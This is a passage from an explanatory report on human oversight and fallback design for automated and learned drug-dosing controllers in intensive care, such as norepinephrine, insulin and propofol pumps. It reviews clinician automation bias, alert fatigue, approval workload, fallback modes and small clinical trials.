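| Approving every change | The pump stays at 0.10 until someone accepts a recommended 0.15 | Judging each dose before it takes effect, and being available in time |
| Supervising with power to override | The pump moves to 0.15 unless someone intervenes | Watching closely enough to notice a bad change and step in |
| Setting targets and limits | A doctor orders a target blood pressure and a maximum dose of 0.30, and the controller chooses doses within that range | Anticipating what the patient may need, and revising the order when the patient changes |
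| Reviewing afterwards | A doctor reads the record of doses at the end of the shift | Spotting problems in a long record, too late to prevent harm already done |

Approval and supervision differ in practice when the clinician does nothing. A controller that needs approval leaves the dose the same, while a supervised controller changes it. Leaving the dose alone is safer when the recommendation is wrong, but it can be deadly when a patient in shock needs more vasopressor.

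Intensive care doctors typically set a target for blood pressure or urine output, and the bedside nurse adjusts the dose within a reasonable range to reach it (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Having doctors set targets and limits for a controller is therefore the form of oversight closest to current practice. Requiring a doctor to approve every change would give doctors more work than they have now. Nurses could approve the changes instead, but the Imperial College experiments described below tested only doctors.

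### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

The FDA's 2023 guidance defines four effects that can weaken oversight, including automation bias and complacency. Automation bias leads a doctor to accept a value such as 0.40 without checking it because the software recommended it. Complacency means monitoring the technology less often or less vigilantly because users have come to expect fewer errors. It is the main danger for someone supervising a controller that has worked well for weeks.

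Loss of situational awareness means that the user knows less about the patient or the device because the device makes and carries out the decisions. A doctor who has set a target and left may not know that the dose has tripled. Skill degradation means that users become less able to make and carry out decisions when automation consistently does this for them. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopy.

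The FDA wrote these definitions for devices that adjust treatment automatically, but most of the effects can also occur when a device only recommends treatment. A doctor who approves doses practises judging them but gets little practice at working one out from scratch.

### The Imperial College experiments

Festor and colleagues ran their experiment in a simulated intensive care ward at Imperial College London. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctor prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation, and then prescribed again. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, making four safe and two unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctor also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine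 were about to give it automatically.

Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would probably have rejected the advice.

Unsafe recommendations should be much rarer in a hospital than in the simulation, where they made up one in three. About 2% of the original AI Clinician's recommendations were unsafe by the four definitions that the York and Imperial groups used. If doctors responded to 1,000 such recommendations as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one objection in eighteen would concern an unsafe dose. The other objections would not necessarily harm anyone, since the doctor would usually give a reasonable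 dose instead, but they would remove much of the benefit of a good controller. According to Medical Economics, distrust of algorithms is a common finding and is strongest among highly trained experts.

The doctors also changed their norepinephrine dose more after unsafe advice, by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Those who changed it most tended to ask for a second opinion, which protects patients if a colleague is available. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse then followed a script to argue for letting the machine go ahead, trying up to three times. Two doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted an unsafe recommendation. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward.

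The test was probably easier than real work. The doctors had no time pressure, and they had chosen a dose before they saw the advice. More importantly, the unsafe doses were extreme. A range limit could block many extreme overdoses without a doctor's help. Clinicians are most needed for doses that look ordinary but are wrong for the patient, and the simulation provides little evidence of how often they would catch those.

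### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose that software explain its recommendations so that doctors can tell when the reasoning is wrong. In the Imperial simulation, the screen showed four explanations next to the recommended dose: how much better that dose scored than the alternatives, its predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most influential measurements, and the three most influential training examples.

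Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) when recommendations were unsafe and 704 when they were safe. The extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation itself. Explanations received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of individual explanations did not match how much they looked at them.

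Festor and colleagues also report that the doctors did not look back at the patient, monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice. This matters for the argument that clinicians contribute information from outside the record. The doctors had already assessed the patient, so they may have relied on memory, but a doctor approving the tenth change of the night may be relying on an assessment from hours earlier.

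An earlier experiment with a larger sample, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a recommendation from the AI Clinician, or the same recommendation with a list of the measurements that had most influenced it.

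| What the doctor saw | Average difference from the dose without advice: fluid (mL per hour) | Norepinephrine or equivalent (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed the doses significantly, and the explanation had no additional effect. Some doctors said the listed measurements did not make physiological sense. Because there is no agreed correct dose in sepsis, the experiment could not show whether the changes would have helped patients. It suggests that a simple list of reasons has little effect on what doctors do, and neither Imperial experiment produced evidence that explanations help them reject bad advice.

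### Imperfect advice in difficult cases

The most favourable evidence for clinician approval comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026), which first tested a learned model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the model's recommendations had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. In patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the estimate was lower for the model than for clinicians, but not significantly.

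The team then gave 228 American critical care doctors between four and six difficult cases each. The doctors chose a fluid and vasopressor plan for the next four hours. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible plan. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without advice.

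| Condition | Optimal plans chosen | Optimal plans if doctors had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors given a single recommendation did much better than the advice they received. They may also have done better than doctors without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some doctors wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

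Doctors who received advice chose the exact recommended plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for doctors without advice, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the advice was poor, many chose a plan one step away from it, for example with the same fluid but a different level of vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study with 24 intensive care clinicians, had found a similar tendency to accept the recommended fluid while adjusting the vasopressor. An approval screen should therefore let clinicians edit the dose, because a screen with only "accept" and "reject" would prevent the behaviour that helped most in the newer experiment.

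Results in diagnosis are less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

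Researchers also need to know how often clinicians would make the same mistakes without advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion made a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software hid its wrong suggestion, doctors still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, so many of the apparent cases of automation bias may have been ordinary errors.

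According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, people defer more to advice that is hard to verify. This is a reason to expect doctors to defer too much to dosing advice. A radiologist can look at the image again, but a doctor has no quick way to check whether 0.25 or 0.35 is the better dose for the next hour.

Withholding doubtful advice does not fully solve the problem either. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure, in which patients may need antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. Clinicians made 62% of treatment decisions correctly without AI, but only 50% when they saw wrong predictions. For another group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. This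 partly restored accuracy, but clinicians left more patients without a treatment they needed than they had without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, whereas evaluations of confidence gates often assume that clinicians decide deferred cases as if the software did not exist.

### Overridden alerts

When a controller requests approval many times a day, its requests resemble the alerts that hospital software already produces. Staff who receive too many alerts start to dismiss them unread, which is called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and that overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians miss true warnings.

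How forceful an alert is makes a large difference to how often it stops a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialist hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings intercepted 54.2%, and reminders intercepted just under 1%. Most alerts about dose or frequency were warnings. Staff might resent or work around the alerts if all of them were mandatory, since the hospital had 68,341 warnings and only 3,427 mandatory alerts.

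Clinicians sometimes have good reason to override an alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason was that they planned to repeat the measurement, which is sensible if the reading might be false. Override rates also vary between specialties. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 4% of genetic alerts about these drugs in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology.

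Infusion pumps are the closest comparison for dosing. Many can warn staff about a large change in rate or a dose above a soft limit, which staff can override. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, override rates differed considerably even between hospitals that used the pumps' drug limits equally often. Hospitals with more alerts about rate changes tended to use the drug limits less. The correlation was weak and does not show which caused which, but it is compatible with staff avoiding a safety feature that interrupts them too much.

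In all these cases, the software flagged decisions that clinicians had already made. A learned controller instead proposes changes for clinicians to accept or reject. Fatigue could then have the opposite effect, because pressing "accept" may be the easiest way to clear a request.

### The pace of the loop

Approving each change takes time. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, doctors took a median of 106 seconds per decision, with each patient's history already summarised for them. The table applies that figure to a unit with 20 patients.

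| Time between decisions | Approvals per patient per day | Approvals per day in the unit | Clinician time per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 6 | 120 | 3.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 24 | 480 | 14 hours |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 1,920 | 57 hours |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 5,760 | 170 hours |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 172,800 | 5,088 hours |

Approving a dose every four hours is feasible, especially since doctors would review many of these patients anyway. Hourly approval would take more than half of one person's time around the clock. At five-minute intervals, the unit would need seven people who did nothing else. If a setting changed every ten seconds, nobody could finish reading one change before the next arrived.

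These estimates may be too low. In the eye-tracking study, doctors spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each scenario, including assessing the patient and answering the researchers' questions. At that rate, even four-hourly approval would take almost 11 hours a day. Clinicians could handle requests faster by giving each one less thought, but then their approval would offer little protection.

Approval also adds a delay to the control loop. If a doctor answers ten minutes after a blood pressure reading, the dose is based on the patient's condition ten minutes earlier. This hardly matters for a decision made every four hours, but if a controller recalculates every five minutes, two newer recommendations would already be waiting. The software could cancel old requests, but if the patient's condition was changing fast, it might cancel each one before anyone could answer.

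The possible benefits of automation that FDA lists include treating patients safely when manual control would be too slow and relieving staff of simple readjustments. Requiring clinicians to approve every change gives up both benefits. For fast control loops, the realistic alternative is for clinicians to set targets and limits and approve only unusually large changes.

### Making approval more reliable

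Defenders of oversight can reply that clinicians would catch more errors with a better screen. It could show the current dose, the proposed dose, the size of the change, the reading behind it and how old that reading is. It should also show the total change since a clinician last examined the patient. In the earlier example of a faulty controller, norepinephrine rose from 0.10 to 0.50 in eight steps of 0.05. Each step looks harmless on its own, so a tired doctor might approve all eight.

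The experiments give less support for showing the reason for a change, because explanations had little effect on the Imperial doctors. A short reason that staff can check at the bedside may work better than a ranking of 48 variables. For example, a nurse who reads "Blood pressure has fallen to 50" would know to check the sensor.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Clinicians could therefore enter their own dose before seeing the software's, an approach the Imperial researchers used. This would also help staff keep their dosing skills, though it would take too long for frequent decisions.

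A warning about doubtful advice can help as well. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two additions, and a green light for a wrong answer could make doctors more likely to accept it.

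For large changes, the hospital could require a second person to agree. The Imperial results give some support for this. Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves, and the share rises to 92% when those they referred to a colleague are included. If two doctors each caught 83% of unsafe doses independently, 3% would get past both. In practice their judgments would not be independent, because doctors share training and may influence each other, as the nurse influenced two doctors in the simulation. The second person should therefore judge the dose before learning what the first decided. The rule should count the total change since the last approved dose, as with the forced reviews described earlier.

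General training in AI does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those given error-free advice. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the bias. Practice on the failures of a particular controller, such as a false pressure reading or a dose that creeps upward, might work better than a general course, but this trial did not test it.

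Hospitals can measure how often staff override the controller, but an override rate of 2% could reflect excellent recommendations or inattentive staff. The rate is more informative if the software also records the size of each change, the clinician's reason and the dose the patient received instead. A more direct test is to insert known errors into simulated cases and count how many of them staff catch. If staff caught 25 of 30, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 66% and 93%, so a unit would need to combine results from several sessions to tell whether its checks were getting worse.

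## What should happen when the controller stops

Under each of the four approaches, the controller's dose sometimes does not reach the patient, and the pump still has to do something in the meantime. This happens when a supervisor blocks a request, a confidence gate defers a decision, or a clinician takes ten minutes to approve a change. The sensor can also fail, even if the policy was trained perfectly.

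An automated car with a fault can often reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside. Many treatments have no equivalent. A patient in septic shock may die if norepinephrine stops, but if it continues unchecked after the shock has passed, blood pressure can become dangerously high. Designers have therefore chosen different fallbacks, and a fallback that is safe for one drug can be lethal for another.

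### Fallback modes and fallback values

FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The definition comes from clause 3.11 of the international standard IEC 60601-1-10. A fallback value is only the dose that applies when the controller's output is rejected or missing, and automatic control may continue afterwards.

Suppose norepinephrine is running at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the controller outputs 4.0 at 13:00. The clipping formula described earlier, with a step limit of 0.05, would raise the dose to 0.25. Because the output is nonsensical, it makes more sense to reject it and fall back to 0.20. If the controller outputs 0.22 at 13:15, it can remain in control. If it outputs 4.0 again at 13:15 and 13:30, it is probably faulty, and the device should enter a fallback mode and alert staff.

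A fallback mode starts only when the device detects a fault, so it does not protect against undetected faults, such as a sensor that has slipped but still gives a plausible reading.

The FDA does not prescribe one fallback for all devices. It notes that safe measures differ between patient populations, places of use and clinical workflows. It asks manufacturers to describe every fallback mode and to verify that each one works, including that users can do what it requires.

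### The possible fallbacks

The simplest fallback is to continue the last dose. This avoids a sudden change, and in a stable patient the last dose is usually a good guess at the next one. It does harm if the last dose was already wrong. For example, if a slipped sensor has led the controller to raise norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.30, the patient would stay at 0.30. The device could return to the dose it was giving before the readings became doubtful, but that would mean a sudden cut while the patient's blood pressure can't be measured reliably.

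Returning to a preset dose works well when the patient has a known background need. Insulin pumps, for example, already store a schedule of basal rates, but vasopressors have no such schedule. A preset of 0.10 would cut the dose by three quarters for a patient on 0.40 and double it for a patient on 0.05. Clinicians could reduce this problem by confirming a backup dose for each patient at the start of a shift, although the right dose may change within the hour.

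A gradual move to a conservative dose gives staff more time than an immediate switch. Halving a norepinephrine dose of 0.40 takes more than two hours at the slow rate considered earlier, 0.02 every 15 minutes. The patient's blood pressure may fall during that time with no working sensor to show it, so a slow decrease is safer for drugs where excess is the main danger. The final draft of IEC's 2020 amendment to the standard gives the example of equipment that reduces a sedative or opioid infusion at a predetermined rate when the patient's oxygen saturation or breathing rate falls too low.

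Suspending delivery is safest when the treatment is the immediate danger and the patient can manage without it for a while. The clearest case is insulin when the patient's glucose is falling. Suspending a ventilator would usually be the worst choice.

A simpler, hand-designed controller can take over if a usable sensor remains. It might replace a learned policy that keeps producing absurd requests, or run on an arm cuff after the arterial line has failed. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) suggests the cuff as a fallback channel. The paper also describes an early system that used a very simple rule. It infused the vasopressor phenylephrine at 100 micrograms per minute whenever systolic pressure fell below the patient's baseline and stopped when it rose above. The system kept 94.6% of measurements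 within 20% of the target, though the pressure tended to swing around the target.

More elaborate control can do worse when the signal is noisy. A later system, DIVA, chose between two vasopressors by fixed rules. Its successor, ADIVA, also adjusted the speed of each injection to the pressure trend, but its typical error was 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for DIVA. This supports using a simple controller as a backup, but these systems treated obstetric patients, whose blood pressure problems are very different from septic shock.

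The last option is to hand over to a person. This is often necessary, but the patient may get worse control. Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond after blood pressure falls too low. In studies of major surgery and critical care, pressure was too low for less than 2% of the time under automatic norepinephrine control, compared with 12% to 26% under manual control. Handover also requires an interim dose for the pump to deliver until the person arrives.

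### Why the speed of the treatment matters

The choice depends mainly on how soon each option becomes dangerous compared with how soon someone can take over. Let R be the time until a person takes control, Tₛ the time the patient can safely go without treatment, and Tₕ the time the last dose can safely continue unchecked. Then

suspending is acceptable if R < Tₛ, and holding is acceptable if R < Tₕ.

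If R is longer than both, the device needs a second sensor and a backup controller, or the hospital needs staff closer to the patient.

Norepinephrine has a very short Tₛ. Its half-life is two minutes, so a quarter of the drug remains four minutes after the infusion stops, and about 3% after ten. A change in the infusion takes three to five minutes to affect blood pressure, according to Felippe and colleagues, so if a nurse restarts the drug three minutes after it stops, the pressure may not recover until six to eight minutes after the interruption began. Keeping the dose constant gives more time in a stable patient, but possibly very little in one who is bleeding.

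Insulin acts over hours, so an error takes longer to show and to undo. Suppose a patient's scheduled rate is 0.6 units per hour, and the pump is delivering 2.4 to correct high glucose when the sensor fails. Holding the higher rate adds 1.8 units every hour. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, holding for 20 minutes eventually lowers it by an extra 24 mg/dL, one hour by 72 and four hours by 288. A short hold is harmless for most people, but holding the rate overnight could cause severe low glucose. This is a good reason for the Omnipod 5's rule of delivering no more than the preprogrammed basal rate after 20 minutes without sensor data.

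| Treatment | If delivery stops | If the last dose continues | Sensible fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin | Glucose rises over hours | A high rate can cause low glucose hours later | Brief hold, then the scheduled basal rate |
| Vasopressor | Pressure can collapse within minutes | Pressure may become too high as the patient recovers, or too low if they get worse | Hold, call staff at once, use a second pressure sensor |
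| Propofol | The patient may wake, within minutes after a short infusion | Sedation may become too deep and lower the blood pressure | Hold the estimated drug concentration and call the nurse |
| Oxygen | Saturation can fall within a minute or so | Too little soon injures organs, and prolonged excess can damage a premature baby's eyes | Hold or use a preset for the patient, never below 21% |
| Mechanical ventilation | A patient who cannot breathe alone may die within minutes | Settings gradually become less suitable | Continue at the last or backup settings |

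The propofol row follows a real system. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* describes controllers that adjust propofol using the bispectral index (BIS), a measure of sedation calculated from brain activity. If the signal quality index falls below 50%, the system stops using the BIS, holds propofol at the most recent estimated concentration at its site of action, and alerts the nurse. To hold that concentration, the system lowers the pump rate over time, because propofol builds up in the body's tissues and a constant rate would gradually raise the concentration.

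*Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* warns that a PID controller may become erratic when artifacts leave it without a measured value, and judges a model-based controller probably safer. A model of how the drug spreads through the body can continue to estimate the concentration without a BIS reading, but it cannot detect that a particular patient needs more or less of the drug than usual.

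Ventilators have an advantage because they contain two kinds of control loop. Von Platen and colleagues distinguish loops that regulate the machine, such as the one that keeps inspired oxygen at the clinician's setting, from loops that regulate the patient's measurements. If the oxygen sensor on the patient's finger fails, the loop that relies on it has to stop, but the ventilator can keep delivering breaths at the existing settings. A learned controller that only adjusts those settings can therefore fail without stopping the breaths, as long as it runs separately from the ventilator's basic functions.

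### What triggers a fallback

Missing data is the easiest trigger to define. For controllers that use an arm cuff, Felippe and colleagues recommend notifying a clinician when two consecutive measurements are unavailable. The alert then comes two minutes after the last good reading if the cuff inflates every minute, but ten minutes after it if the cuff inflates every five, which may be too late for a patient on norepinephrine. A limit on the age of the last good reading would be a better rule.

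Software can reject a pressure of 400 or a fall of 60 points in one second, but it has to compare a plausible false reading with something else to detect it. *Hybrid Intelligent System to Perform Fault Detection on BIS Sensor During Surgeries* describes a model that predicts the BIS from muscle activity and the propofol dose, then compares the prediction with the sensor reading. A large difference may indicate a fault. The system could require two or three out-of-range readings in a row before it reacts.

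Requiring several out-of-range readings in a row before fallback reduces false alarms but delays the response to real faults. If 1% of good readings fall outside the expected range by chance and the sensor gives one reading a minute, a single-reading rule would trigger about 14 false fallbacks a day. If the errors were independent, requiring two readings in a row would reduce this to about one a week, and requiring three would reduce it to about one every two years. Real disturbances often last for several readings, so the improvement would be smaller. A sudden haemorrhage also makes blood pressure depart from its predicted value, and a controller that treats this as a sensor fault will stop when the patient needs a fast response.

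Some sensors are most likely to fail when treatment is most intense. Finger cuffs that measure blood pressure continuously can lose their signal when small vessels narrow, and vasopressors narrow these vessels, so the last dose before such a failure may be unusually high.

Pump faults need a different arrangement because a controller that has lost contact with the pump cannot change the pump's mode. Felippe and colleagues warn that an outdated command can remain in force after communication fails. They recommend that the devices exchange regular "heartbeat" messages so that each can detect the loss of the other. The pump also needs its own fallback for when contact is lost. OpenAPS partly achieves this with temporary basal rates, which expire after a set time and return the pump to its normal schedule unless a new command arrives.

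A controller can also fail while every component works, for example when the dose stays at its maximum but the patient does not reach the target. In *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation*, Gholami, Haddad and colleagues (2021) recommend that the system alert a clinician to take over when fluid does not produce the expected response. Three of the four researchers have stock or options in a company with a patent application for such a system, but this recommendation limits what the product may do without a clinician.

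Repeated deferrals by a confidence gate should also count as a trigger. A single deferral needs only a fallback value while the clinician decides, but six in a row suggest that the controller is unsuited to the patient. Staff might then do better to take over entirely than to keep answering requests.

### How long a held value can stand

A device that holds the dose keeps treatment the same. This is easy to confuse with holding the last reading while the controller keeps running, which can change the dose without any new information about the patient. Felippe and colleagues consider holding the last reading acceptable for very short gaps but hazardous during a prolonged loss of signal.

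The integral term of a PID controller can keep raising the dose after readings stop if the controller continues to use the last one. Suppose the target blood pressure is 65 mmHg, the last reading is 55, and the integral term raises the dose by 0.001 micrograms per kilogram per minute, every minute, for each mmHg of error. The error of 10 then adds 0.01 every minute. After ten minutes without a new reading, the dose has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, even if the patient's pressure has already reached the target. Engineers call this integral windup and prevent it by freezing the integral term whenever the reading is missing or the pump is at its limit.

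A learned policy can mistake an old measurement for a current one if its software fills each gap with the last recorded value. Giving the policy the age of each measurement may help, but only if the training records contained enough gaps of similar length. A simple rule outside the policy that stops control when the latest reading is too old does not depend on training.

The maximum hold should follow from Tₕ and should be shorter when the patient has recently been unstable. A norepinephrine dose that has not changed for three hours can probably be held longer than one that doubled in the last ten minutes.

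### Alarms and handover

The FDA advises manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls, and what training they need to respond safely. A fallback needs to remain safe through a slow response, not just an average one. If nurses answer 95% of alarms within two minutes but take fifteen minutes for the rest, a fallback that is safe for only five minutes will fail for one alarm in twenty.

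The device should call for more help while the held dose is still safe. If a held dose is safe for ten minutes, the device could sound a bedside alarm immediately, call a second nurse after two minutes and a doctor after five. Waiting ten minutes to call them would leave no safe time to respond. Doing this for every brief loss of signal would add to the alert fatigue described earlier, so gaps of a few seconds should produce only a message on the screen.

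The person who responds also needs to know what has happened. FDA uses the term "exit criteria" for the information that a device gives its user when an automated mode ends. After a sensor disconnects, this could include the reason for the change, the amount of drug given under automatic control, the recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. A useful message might read "Pressure signal lost at 13:02. Norepinephrine held at 0.20, up from 0.10 at noon. Check the arterial line." Without the noon dose for comparison, a nurse may not realise that the patient was getting worse.

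FDA also recommends that the fallback mode not impede the user from taking over safely. A pump that does not respond to its own keypad until the controller reconnects would not meet this recommendation. A screen that looks the same in automatic and fallback modes would also fall short, because staff might think the controller was still responding to the patient.

### Resuming control without a jump in dose

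The propofol system described above resumes automatic control as soon as accurate BIS readings return, which saves work and shortens the time without feedback. Under the IEC amendment, equipment that stops an infusion when a measurement crosses a limit counts as a physiologic closed-loop system only if it also restarts the infusion based on that measurement. The decision to restart is therefore part of controlling the patient and needs the same care as any other dosing decision.

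One danger is that the controller restarts from an old calculation. Suppose a PID controller was giving 0.40 when the signal failed, and a nurse then reduced the dose to 0.25. When the signal returns, the error is 10 points and the proportional constant is 0.002, so the proportional term contributes 0.02. If the controller still has its old integral term of 0.38, its first command is 0.40, a jump of 0.15. To avoid this, it should set

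integral term = current dose − proportional term − derivative term.

With a derivative term of zero, the integral term starts at 0.23, and the first command is 0.25, the dose the nurse chose. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

A learned policy has no integral term to reset, so it needs another solution. If it selects a change from the current dose, as in Zou and colleagues' design, it can start from the nurse's dose. If it selects an absolute dose, a step limit can slow the first change. Neither method accounts for treatment given while the policy was off, so FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter that treatment. For example, if a patient injects 4 units of insulin by hand and does not record them, a controller that assumes each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL will forecast a glucose level 160 mg/dL too high and may add more insulin.

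Control can also switch on and off repeatedly when the signal is borderline. If the controller stops and resumes at the same signal quality, such as 50%, a signal that moves between 49% and 51% could alarm the nurse dozens of times an hour. Requiring a higher quality to resume, such as 70% for two minutes, would prevent most of this. After a long interruption, or when a clinician has switched the controller off, it is safer to require a person to confirm the restart.

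### Recorded failures

Loss of automatic control is common enough to plan for. In the early phenylephrine study, monitoring failures forced an interruption in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disrupted the arm-cuff readings. Felippe and colleagues also cite two studies in which communication with the infusion pump failed. They report causes including third-party drivers and mismatched protocols, which led to late or missing dose updates.

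A 2024 recall shows how a failure outside the controller can disable its fallback. Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app for its insulin pump because the app could crash and restart repeatedly. The extra communication drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and insulin delivery stopped. By mid-April of that year, 224 injuries and no deaths had been reported. A pump without power cannot return to the scheduled basal rate, so the user's safety depended on noticing the battery warnings or the rising glucose.

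Published trials report such failures incompletely. Felippe and colleagues find that researchers often report reliability problems less fully than blood pressure results, and that many describe delays in manual takeover without measuring them. The propofol study was stricter, counting any emergency takeover by the nurse as a system failure. FDA recommends that devices log every switch to a fallback mode and every clinician intervention, and that manufacturers use clinical studies to examine how users respond to faults. A hospital could use those logs to compare its response times with how long each fallback is safe.

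## What trials in patients show about guarded controllers

All of these safeguards have to work with real nurses, sensors and pumps, and only trials in people can test that. Few such trials have tested learned controllers, and most of those were small. Hand-designed control loops have a longer record, which is useful evidence about limits and alarms but can't show what mistakes a learned rule would make.

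### Learned controllers tested in people

Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, developed and tested a reinforcement learning controller in simulation, then let it give propofol to healthy volunteers. Its control was more accurate and more stable than the published results for other systems, but this was not a controlled comparison, because other teams had tested those systems on different people. Healthy volunteers are also much easier to anesthetize than patients who are bleeding or taking several other drugs. The team called for more rigorous clinical study.

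The developers of the University of Virginia's Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas trained a neural network to reproduce the doses of a hand-designed insulin controller. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists three earlier randomised trials of the original controller. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomised trials, reports that the training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days.

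Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each controller, in random order. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 86.1% of the time with the network controller and 87.3% with the original controller. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. When both controllers received the same inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. In someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, an hour of that difference changes glucose by about 1 mg/dL. The researchers observed no adverse events.

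In UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, Boris Kovatchev, one of the developers, calls the study the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas. The neural network that chose the doses imitated a controller that engineers had designed and tested. The trial therefore supports replacing a proven controller with a faster copy, but it provides little evidence about a policy that finds its own doses, as the AI Clinician's did. Copying also makes testing easier, because engineers can run both controllers on the same inputs and count the disagreements, but sepsis has no trusted controller to copy.

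A later Virginia system, AIDANET, uses a network small enough for a pump, at 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a trial in which six adults used AIDANET at home for a week and their own commercial systems for another week. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If a controller doses every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day. Average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 with usual care. The main guardrail outside the controller was remote safety monitoring, which few people would have in ordinary use. With six participants and no statistical tests, the trial tested only feasibility.

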